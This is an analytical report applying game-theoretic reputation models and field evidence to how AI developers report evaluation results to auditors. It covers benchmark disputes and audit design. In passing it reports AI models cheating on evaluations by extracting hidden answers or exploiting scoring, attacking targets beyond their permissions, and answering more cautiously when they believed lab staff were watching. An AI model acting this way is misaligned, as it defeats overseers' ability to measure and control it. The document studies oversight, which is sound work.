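In the experiment in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2020), senders could stay honest for as long as they liked. In each round, a project was good or bad with equal probability, and only the sender knew which. The sender recommended investing or not investing, and the receiver then invested fully, partly or not at all. The sender earned $3 if the receiver invested fully, $1 if the receiver invested partly and nothing otherwise, whether the project was good or bad. The receiver earned $3 for investing fully in a good project or staying out of a bad one, nothing for investing fully in a bad project or staying out of a good one, and $2 for investing partly in either. Investing fully therefore made sense only if a recommended project was at least two-thirds likely to be good.

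After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another. Each person went through 20 of these relationships, with a new partner each time. Each version of the game had three sessions of 14 or 16 people.

In the last eight relationships, senders admitted that a project was bad only 26% of the time, which wasn't significantly more often than when people changed partners every round. Receivers mostly responded sensibly. Recommended projects were good 57% of the time, too rarely to justify full investment, and receivers invested fully in only a quarter of cases, where if anything they trusted too much.

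This was surprising because people tend to be more honest in one-round games than theory predicts, and here honesty could have been an equilibrium. The difficulty was how to share the gains. Suppose the receiver believes the sender and stays out of every project the sender admits is bad. An admission then costs the sender $3 in the current round. In each later round, the sender earns $1.50 on average from honesty, compared with $1 if the receiver ignores its reports and always invests partly. With a 75% chance of continuing after each round, the pair can expect three more rounds. Over those rounds honesty gains the sender only $1.50 in total, less than the $3 cost of the admission, so the sender earns more by lying.

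If the receiver invests partly after an admission, even though it would do better to stay out, the admission costs the sender only $2. It also protects an extra $1 in each later round, or $3 in all, so the sender earns more by being honest. The receiver also earns more, averaging $2.50 per round instead of $2. Economists call the extra payment to the sender an *information rent*.

Wilson and Vespa tried several ways of helping pairs to reach such an arrangement. The table shows the last eight relationships.

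| Version of the game | Bad projects the sender admits to | Recommended projects that are good | Recommendations followed by full investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners | 26% | 57% | 25% |
| Receiver also sees the sender's rule | 32% | 59% | 30% |
| Receiver can pay the sender | 57% | 69% | 47% |
| Partners chat before they start | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the first 12 relationships, the chat group could not talk and behaved much like the other pairs. After chat was allowed, about three quarters of the conversations mentioned the arrangement with the information rent. One sender promised to tell the truth every time if the receiver would choose the middle option after bad news, "so i still make a dollar". Only 7% of the conversations about the arrangement mentioned a punishment for breaking it.

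In the second version, the sender chose in advance what to say about each kind of project. After the round, the receiver saw both choices, so a dishonest rule was visible even when the project turned out to be good. The rule wasn't binding, because the sender could choose a different one in the next round. In Mathevet and colleagues' theory, a patient sender whose lying rate is visible can earn its full commitment payoff. In the experiment, showing the receiver the rule made no significant difference to honesty. Transparency didn't help much while the two sides had no agreement about what the sender would get for admitting bad news.

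Binding rules seem to work better. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) varied the probability that a sender could revise its reporting rule after learning the facts. Their results broadly supported Kamenica and Gentzkow's account of what commitment does, although participants did not match its exact predictions.

In our reporting game, an admission earns the developer nothing, as it earned Wilson and Vespa's senders nothing when receivers stayed out. An auditor might get more honest reports if it answered an admission with a restricted release instead of a rejection, as long as the restrictions made the model safe enough. The students may have needed this help more than a developer would, since they expected only four rounds with each partner. Developers and auditors can also talk to each other, so they should find it easier to agree on terms.

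### When a sender leaves something out

The sender in all these games has to say something, but a developer can also leave out a bad result, as in the earlier example of publishing only the best of several test runs. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a game in which the sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and must either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess.

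In theory, staying silent shouldn't help a sender. If senders hid only 1s and 2s, equally often, receivers would guess 1.5 after a silence, so a sender with a 2 would do better to reveal it. The same argument works for any larger group of hidden numbers, since the highest is above the average. Only a sender with a 1 has no reason to speak, so receivers should treat every silence as a 1.

In the experiment, senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the missing numbers. Senders predicted receivers' reactions fairly accurately and withheld more when they expected more generous guesses. They could exploit this weakness in receivers' reasoning without first having to build trust.

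Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers didn't get repeated feedback. Experience can therefore help, but only if receivers find out what senders withheld. An auditor that never hears about unpublished test runs gets no such feedback. Its task is also harder than that of the receivers in the experiment, who knew that a number existed even when the sender didn't report it.

### Professional and amateur investors

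Investors can compare stock analysts' recommendations with how the shares later performed. Recommendations are generally biased upwards, especially when the analyst is *affiliated*, meaning that their employer has underwritten the company's shares and so benefits from good publicity. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, used New York Stock Exchange data to compare how large and small traders reacted to recommendations. Large trades came mostly from institutions and small ones from individuals.

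Large traders adjusted for the bias. They bought after a "strong buy", did nothing unusual after a "buy", and sold after a "hold", as if each recommendation were one step too favourable. Small traders took the recommendations literally, buying after a "buy" and doing nothing after a "hold". Malmendier and Shanthikumar also found that large traders discounted positive recommendations more when the analyst was affiliated, while small traders did not. The small traders' portfolios underperformed.

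Professional investors could also suspect particular analysts before anyone had exposed them. *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts’ Misleading Behavior* (De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, 2007) examined 50 cases, drawn from a legal settlement over Wall Street research, in which analysts said one thing in public and believed another. As the misleading reports came out, institutions reduced their holdings. Large trades were mostly sales, and small trades were mostly purchases.

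In the laboratory, by contrast, deceived receivers became warier within a few games. One possible reason for the difference is that the market keeps gaining new small investors who haven't been deceived yet, a point Ettinger and Jehiel make about experience in general. Individuals may also not connect a loss with the analyst who caused it, because a share price can fall for many reasons, whereas receivers in the laboratory are shown every lie.

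The professionals also did better than many laboratory receivers. They had the time, data and financial motive to study analysts' incentives, as an expert auditor of AI developers should. But they may have had their own information about the companies, so they might have made some of their sales even without discounting what analysts said. We can't use the trading records to separate these explanations or to judge whether the professionals discounted by the right amount.

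*Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) tested whether analysts exaggerated on purpose by comparing their recommendations with the earnings forecasts they issued at the same time. An analyst who sincerely overrated a stock should be too optimistic in both. Instead, many analysts combined very positive recommendations with more restrained forecasts, particularly when they had a conflict of interest. Small traders followed the recommendations but not the forecasts, so exaggerating the recommendations was enough to influence them.

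Earnings forecasts are also easier to check than stock recommendations, because companies soon announce their actual earnings, while no particular date settles whether "buy" was bad advice. An AI developer that wanted to mislead might similarly report individual test scores carefully, since others can reproduce them, but too readily conclude overall that a model is below a threshold.

### Managers with a forecasting record

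Company managers publish earnings forecasts too, and audited accounts later show the actual earnings. This is close to the checking that the reputation models assume. The accounts regularly provide a check on every forecast, including those that investors didn't believe, so a distrusted manager can still earn trust.

In *Prior Forecasting Accuracy and Investor Reaction to Management Earnings Forecasts*, Amy Hutton and Phillip Stocken found that share prices moved more in response to a forecast when the company's earlier forecasts had been accurate. Investors therefore discount each company's forecasts according to its record, as the models predict, and don't just apply a standard discount to all managers.

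But a manager's forecasts can be accurate for reasons other than honesty. An honest manager of a volatile company will make larger errors than an honest manager of a stable one, so investors would be right to react more to the stable company's forecasts even if they were certain that both managers were honest. Managers can also choose when to issue forecasts, and they may stay silent when they are unsure. The study is still good evidence that a public record affects how much people rely on the next report. It is weaker evidence that investors are learning about a manager's type, and it provides no evidence about developers with only a few checked reports.

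### Polluters who chose their auditors

The strongest field evidence on how to make reports more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting plants had to hire an outside audit firm to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. In our terms, the audit firm was the sender and the regulator was the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a two-year trial with 473 plants in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

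About half the plants, chosen at random, continued to hire and pay their own audit firms. For the others, the researchers assigned an audit firm at random and paid it a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians then did "back-checks", repeating some of the measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, the assigned audit firms also earned more if their readings were accurate.

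Under the old system, audit firms reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

The old arrangement was also a repeated game, but it rewarded audit firms that were known for favourable readings. A plant that expected to break the limit would want such a firm, so an honest firm risked losing business. The laboratory games leave out this conflict of interest because no one who prefers an inaccurate report can overrule the receivers. AI developers that choose and pay their own outside testers may create a similar conflict.

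Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This is hard to explain if each firm had a fixed honest or dishonest type. It makes more sense if the firms responded strategically to whoever was paying and checking them.

The trial didn't test how much the regulator should discount a report, and it introduced several changes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Random assignment would be harder with only a few AI developers and qualified testers, who may already know each other well. Back-checks don't need a large market, but they need someone with enough access to the model to rerun the tests.

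## How frontier labs' reported results compare with outside tests

Outsiders sometimes rerun AI developers' tests, but unlike the technicians in Gujarat, they don't pick cases at random. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), independent verification comes weeks to months after a model's release.

Most of the public disputes concern capability scores, which developers want to be high, whereas they want low scores on tests for dangerous abilities. An inflated maths score therefore doesn't falsely clear a dangerous model, and if anything makes the model look more dangerous. But these disputes still show how developers report results they have a stake in, and how others react when an outsider gets a different number.

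### Two disputes from 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished maths problems on which earlier models scored less than 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, ran the released version of o3 and got about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, saw the discrepancy as a reason to examine benchmark claims more closely.

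The two runs differed in several ways. According to BusinessGhana, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. The 25% score may well have been accurate for the model OpenAI had in December, but customers never got that model.

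OpenAI had also paid for the test. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose this until o3 was unveiled. Epoch AI confirmed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, and conceded that it should have explained the relationship more clearly. Despite the funding, Epoch AI published the lower score for o3.

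The other dispute was about Meta's Llama 4. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of the model to LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. That version came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When LMArena later ranked the version Meta had released to the public, it came 32nd, according to a user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

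Meta said it had tuned the submitted version for conversation. The site's rules did not specifically forbid this, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name but had not mentioned that the results didn't apply to the model people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and announced new rules for its leaderboard.

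Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results. Such admissions from insiders are unusual, though "fudged" could mean anything from choosing a flattering version to making up numbers.

### One model, two setups

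The ARC Prize Foundation uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, to test how well a model learns something new. The result depends heavily on the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface.

OpenAI objected to this harness in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise long records. With those two settings on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

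When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on its standard harness and with a "provider adapter" that uses OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard harness and, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, 100% with the adapter.

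Both numbers are correct. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it, which any developer using OpenAI's service can turn on. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, had made the same mistake in its own coverage. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

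Harnesses matter even more for tests of dangerous abilities. A developer that tested for danger with a minimal harness and advertised the same model's strengths with a better one could understate the danger while publishing only accurate numbers. OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, and a difference that large could easily move a model across a danger threshold. Nothing about the ARC-AGI-3 dispute suggests that OpenAI understated danger in this way. But when a model scores below a danger threshold, an auditor needs to know whether the developer used the harness that would have produced the model's highest score.

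### Figures that changed after launch

Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that several figures had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test doubled to 11.5%, but the new score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

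OpenAI said most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because test setups often change in the last days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious. They said developers can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for marketing, and that Astra's system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" behind the hallucination rate.

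The drop of nearly ten points for Fable 5.1 is larger than the noise OpenAI described. But two scores for Anthropic's models on a healthcare test went up, and a company trying to deceive people would have had little reason to restore its own worse hallucination rate a day later, unless Fortune's questions prompted it. Disorganisation seems more likely than deception, though archived web pages can show only that a number changed, not which version was right.

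According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate on its own knowledge benchmark fell from 92% for OpenAI's previous model to 51% for Astra. OpenAI's own figures for the same two models were 12.2% and 4.2%. The tests are too different to compare the levels, but both found a large improvement. OpenAI introduced Astra as the most intelligent model in the world, but Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall intelligence score as its predecessor, and LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that a second testing firm, Vals AI, found no major advance either.

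### Accurate scores on favourable tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

DeepSeek's reported scores seem to have been accurate. CAISI repeated one of the tests, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result. DeepSeek's model scored 90%, close to the 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, an unpublished software test that CAISI built, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. So the gap came mainly from which tests each side used. This could happen without DeepSeek hiding bad results, because developers naturally work hardest on well-known public tests,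 which are also the ones they report.

CAISI also had choices to make about how it tested, and as an American agency it is not a disinterested judge of a Chinese competitor. It committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also acknowledged that its scores on one popular coding test tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of how it sets up the test.

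In July CAISI found much the same with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai claimed that the model ranked between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agreed with Z.ai that it was probably the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) for coding. But the model scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and was significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI again reproduced the developer's figures, this time on two tests. For the maths tests it used a prompt written by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

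Z.ai reported no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards against misuse. CAISI tested all three. It found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and that it never refused on ten tasks that involved writing working cyberattacks. An auditor could not have caught Z.ai falsely reporting that the model was safe in these areas, because Z.ai had published no results to check.

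### Checks on safety claims

OpenAI did make safety claims in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It treated the models as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and released them with extra safeguards. In the reporting game, these classifications are admissions. OpenAI also reported that none of the models reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which is a clear report.

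METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, judging length by the time a skilled person would need. The model kept cheating, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and considered neither figure reliable. It concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, relying partly on long-term trends and on other scores that OpenAI supplied.

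Critical is the level above High, so METR supported a weaker claim than the one in the system card. A model that had crossed the High threshold could have passed the same check. A reader who knew only that METR had tested the model and agreed it was below a threshold could easily miss the difference.

METR and OpenAI did agree about the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that OpenAI had described it in its own system card. This counts in OpenAI's favour, as a confirmed admission counts in the developer's favour in the reporting game.

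After its models attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked targets outside its permission 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Sol's result fits METR's finding that Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. Astra's result is harder for outsiders to judge because OpenAI both built and ran the test.

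METR disagreed with Anthropic over the company's early warning threshold, which is the closest case to a disputed clear report. METR had seen much of the same evidence, so the two differed in judgement rather than measurement. If thresholds leave that much to judgement, even a thorough audit may not produce the definite true or false result that the simplest reputation models assume.

Developers and outsiders can also get different safety results without anyone making a mistake. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a study by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to employees of an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they could make a model look safer in a company's own tests than in an outsider's. Outside checks can be wrong too. When CAISI searched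 the logs of its own agent tests, it found several cases in which models had cheated by finding the solutions or exploiting the scoring.

### Which of these gaps are lies

In the reporting game, the developer can lie only by misreporting a result, but a real gap between reported results and outside tests has at least four possible explanations: the two sides tested under different conditions, or the developer reported only its favourable results, made an honest error, or knowingly stated something false.

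| Case | Likeliest explanation | Would repeating the developer's own test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Different conditions: another version of the model, and probably other problems | No, if the tester had the December version |
| Llama 4 on LMArena | Selective reporting: a specially tuned version | No, the tester would need the released version |
| GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Different conditions: the harness | No, ARC Prize obtained both scores itself |
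| Changing figures for GPT-6 Astra | Probably honest error | Yes, with enough detail to repeat the test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Selective reporting: favourable tests | No, CAISI reproduced the scores it repeated |

No case in the table is a proven false statement, although LeCun's remark leaves open that possibility for Llama 4. In a simple reputation model, such a statement would count as a lie, while an honest error would count as one of the occasional false reports that even an honest developer makes.

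Selective reporting and favourable test conditions are equivalent to misreporting, like the insensitive test in the first example. In the models, they count as lying at some rate, even if every published sentence is true. If the developer fully discloses the conditions, the auditor can allow for them, as readers of ARC Prize's two scores can.

This equivalence holds only if the check eventually reveals whether the model was dangerous. A check that just repeats the published test would have confirmed most of the claims in the table. CAISI found the gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro because it ran tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. Auditors have to choose some of the tests themselves for reputation to discourage the kinds of exaggeration that developers seem to practise.

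### How common the gaps are

We can't use these disputes to estimate how often outside tests confirm developers' reported results, because agreements generally don't make the news. That would require comparing self-reported and independent scores for the same models on the same tests, across many models.

The closest example concerns embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the models' reported scores with the scores they got when given a range of plausible instructions. Most models' reported scores were above the median for that range, whereas only about half would have been if developers had picked instructions at random. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" but stresses that it needn't be intentional, since a developer may report the score from whichever instruction worked best during development. The comparison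 didn't cover frontier chatbots or safety tests, but frontier developers also have many settings to choose from.

The evidence is much weaker for frontier models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, compares results on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro. The best score that a developer reported for its own model was 80%, while the best score in independent runs by the company Scale was about 60%. But Scale hadn't yet tested the newest models, so some of this gap is probably real progress. Measuring how much would require running the same models under both the developers' and Scale's test setups.

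Safety tests are even harder to compare, because outsiders often don't know exactly what the developer did. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among the most detailed available, and found that each included useful details the others left out. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test their models both before and after adding safeguards and report both results. A low score with safeguards on doesn't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the model may still be able to fulfil the requests it refuses if someone removes the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

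### What companies do about outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, examines what happens after outsiders find a problem. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by governments' AI institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. The team classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks.

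Of these findings, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the team found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a definite measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or limiting access, and said publicly that it was responding to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

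The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. The study also didn't measure whether the findings contradicted anything the developers had reported, so it doesn't show how often they file false clears.

In the reporting game, a developer stands to lose future approvals. One binding action in 211 suggests that governments have hardly ever imposed a loss of that kind in response to outside tests. Customers may have reacted more strongly, but the study covered only companies and policymakers.

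### Whether anyone discounted the next report

Reputation works only if people who find a gap between a developer's reported results and outside tests rely less on that developer's next report. There is good evidence that evaluators have become warier of self-reported results in general, but very little that they have become warier of particular developers.

LMArena changed its policies after the Llama 4 dispute, but the new rules applied to every company. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* flags unverified scores and leaves them out of its main analysis, which discounts them entirely even when the lab has a good record. According to TNW, soon after Astra's launch Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index with more private test sets, which are meant to stop anyone from gaming it. Governments are also doing more of their own testing. CAISI has an agreement with the US government's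 central purchasing agency to support AI evaluation during procurement, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

After testing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize decided to publish clearly labelled scores from both harnesses. This partly favoured OpenAI, which had argued for settings like those in the adapter, because the adapter's higher score now appears next to the standard one. Readers can interpret each score correctly, but OpenAI's reports lost no credibility with ARC Prize as a result.

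The press doesn't seem to keep a separate record for each company either. Forlini and TNW both looked critically at OpenAI's figures for Astra and cited the earlier dispute over Meta's Llama 4 as a precedent. Neither mentioned OpenAI's own gap on FrontierMath.

General rules like these may make reports more accurate by making exaggeration harder, but they don't provide the incentive that the reputation models rely on. If one company's exaggeration makes auditors stricter with everyone, an honest competitor loses as much as the one that exaggerated. And if auditors ignore all self-reported scores until someone verifies them, a developer gains nothing from having been accurate in the past.

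Customers and investors may discount particular developers' reports without anyone having measured it. Hutton and Stocken could measure this for company managers because they had many forecasts, the actual earnings and the change in share price after each forecast. A similar study of AI developers would need self-reported results with the exact model version and harness for each, along with independent results under the same conditions. It would also need a measure of how much people relied on each report when it came out, such as how quickly customers switched to the new model or how far forecasters changed their predictions. Researchers could then test whether reliance on one developer's reports fell after people learned of a gap between its reported results and the independent ones, compared with reliance on its competitors' reports over the same months.

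## Whether uncertainty about a lab's type fits the model

Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee requires the auditor to assign some probability to the developer being a type that reports honestly in every round, however much it could gain by lying. Companies aren't obviously like that, because they answer to investors, change managers, and have many people working on their reports who may disagree. The probability can be tiny, but if the auditor were certain that every company would lie for a large enough gain, the theorem would guarantee the developer nothing.

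### Where an honest type could come from

An honest type can be modelled as a player that chooses honesty because of its payoffs. Mailath and Samuelson point out that a type that always takes the same action can be represented as a player that earns 1 whenever it takes that action and 0 otherwise, whatever anyone else does. In the reporting game, this would be a company that cares about telling the truth and is indifferent to approvals. They add that it isn't enough for the action to be the best one within a single round. A company that would never lie for a single approval might still do so if the lie helped it win many more later.

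Suppose a company dislikes each lie as much as losing c approvals. With patience δ, everything it could gain from now on is worth at most 1/(1 − δ) approvals, so if c is larger than that, it will report honestly whatever it expects the auditor to do. The threshold is 10 approvals at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99. Greater patience therefore makes it harder to explain the honest type as an ordinary company with a strong dislike of lying, even though it strengthens the guarantee. However, the honest type needn't be as patient as the strategic developer that imitates it.

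More complicated rules need a different explanation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A well-known 1982 model assumes a small chance that one player follows tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Simply enjoying cooperation wouldn't explain this rule, because a player who did would keep cooperating even after the other player defected.

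*Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even a rational player can have a reason to follow any commitment type's fixed rule. For each commitment type, the paper constructs a "twin" that is free to do anything and maximises the sum of its payoffs from each round. The twin doesn't know its own payoffs. It believes that its choices matter much only if it has met one of several unlikely kinds of opponent, so it plans for those cases, and the commitment type's rule is the only plan that makes sense. An AI company might keep to a strict reporting rule because of an unlikely disaster whose damage it can't estimate.

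The result covers games with a fixed number of rounds, and it requires the possible payoffs to differ substantially from the standard ones. In a game like the prisoner's dilemma, if all the possible payoffs are close to the standard ones, both players defect in every round, however long the game. So the auditor has to believe that the company's interests might be very different from what they seem, though it doesn't have to believe that the company might be unable to lie. Weinstein and Yildiz say their construction depends on players who don't know their own payoffs, and they leave open how much of it would still work without such players.

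### Developers that all want to lie

The model in Pei (2020), *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, has no honest type. It matches the reporting game with perfect checks, except that each false report lowers the developer's payoff by the value of c approvals, and only the developer knows c. Every possible c is below 1, so any developer whose clear reports are trusted would gain from a false clear in that round, and developers differ only in the size of that gain.

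Let μ be the chance that a model is clear and C the highest lying cost that the auditor thinks possible. For a very patient developer, the highest equilibrium payoff approaches

μ × [1 + (C − c) / (2μ + C(1 − 2μ))].

The developer's payoff is approvals per round minus lying costs. In our example, μ is 0.4, and c is 0 for a developer that doesn't mind lying.

| Highest lying cost the auditor thinks possible | Rounds in which the auditor trusts clear reports | Highest payoff for a developer with no lying cost |
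|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 67% | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 96% | 0.77 |
| Just under 1 | Nearly all | 0.80 |

These figures follow because the type of lab most reluctant to lie can't earn more than the honest payoff of 0.4, since there is no more honest type for it to imitate. This also limits what the other types can earn, because the most reluctant type could always copy them.

In the third row, a trusted developer that lies about two thirds of its dangerous models gets 80 approvals per 100 models and tells 40 lies. By copying this developer, the most reluctant liar would earn 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.44 per round, which is too much. The auditor must therefore reject everything in some periods, while the developer keeps filing clear reports. Copying the developer through those periods would lose the most reluctant liar 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 per round. If these periods make up about 4% of all rounds,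 its average falls to 0.4. A developer with no lying cost would lose only its approvals in those rounds and still earn 0.77.

The formula doesn't include the probability of the most reluctant type, so even a small chance that the developer is this type can raise its payoff if it is patient enough. But the formula gives an upper limit on the payoff, whereas Fudenberg and Levine's theorem gives a lower limit. Pei also constructs equilibria in which every type of patient developer earns only 0.4. The developer can therefore profit from its reputation when the auditor is unsure how reluctant it is to lie, but this isn't guaranteed.

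Lying costs also fail to explain the commitment type in earlier sections that steadily lies about nearly two thirds of its dangerous models. That type follows a rule very close to the best binding one in every round, and Pei proves that no developer in this model does that, however much it dislikes lying.

If some developers have lying costs above 1, so that they wouldn't lie for a single approval, their presence can reduce what the others earn. To reach the full commitment payoff, developers that are willing to lie need one of these more honest types to lie sometimes too, so that a false clear doesn't reveal which type sent it. Pei finds that this is possible only if C(k − 1) ≤ 2, where C is the highest lying cost the auditor thinks possible and k is the lowest one above 1. If the only such cost is 1.5, the left-hand side is 0.75 and the condition holds. If the auditor also thinks a cost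 of 5 is possible, it rises to 2.5 and the condition fails, because the developer with a cost of 1.5 can now do better by imitating the one with a cost of 5 and is therefore less willing to lie.

### A company whose type can change

All these models treat the type as permanent. But a company's approach to reporting may depend on who runs it and who writes the reports. In a second group of models, which Mailath and Samuelson survey, a new player with a freshly drawn type may replace the long-lived player after any round, and outsiders don't see the change.

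A developer's old record is less informative if its management may have been replaced. Suppose there is a 10% chance of replacement after each round, and 1% of new managements are the honest type. Even if the developer started out with honest management, the chance that the same management is still there after ten more rounds is only 35%. An auditor may therefore keep making small prediction errors about a developer that always reports honestly. In a bound that Mailath and Samuelson take from Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, the chance of replacement adds −log 0.9, or about 0.105, to the average error per round. In the reporting game at δ = 0.99, this lowers the developer's guarantee from 93% of the honest payoff to 77%. With a 25% chance of replacement the guarantee falls to 49%, and with a 50% chance it disappears.

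These figures assume that managers care about the company's approvals after they leave. If they care only about their own time in charge, a 10% chance of replacement also reduces their patience from 0.99 to about 0.89. The guarantee is then less than a tenth of the honest payoff.

Replacing management can also restore a reputation that a false clear has destroyed. If management can change, there is always at least a 0.1% chance (10% of 1%) that honest management has just taken over. This guarantees a developer with δ = 0.99 about 74% of the honest payoff from any point on, even just after it has been caught lying. A reputation for honesty therefore doesn't have to disappear in the long run, although it does in many models with permanent types.

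However, this makes it harder for an auditor to carry out a threat never to believe a developer again after a false clear. If the auditor expects a distrusted strategic developer to lie every time, an admission would convince it that new, honest management had arrived, and it would start to trust the company again. A strategic developer could therefore end its punishment with one admission. In a similar model adapted from work by Christopher Phelan, firms repeatedly build up a reputation and then exploit it. Mailath and Samuelson note that a reputation built over a long time is no less likely to collapse than one a firm has just started to build.

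### Departures and dismissals

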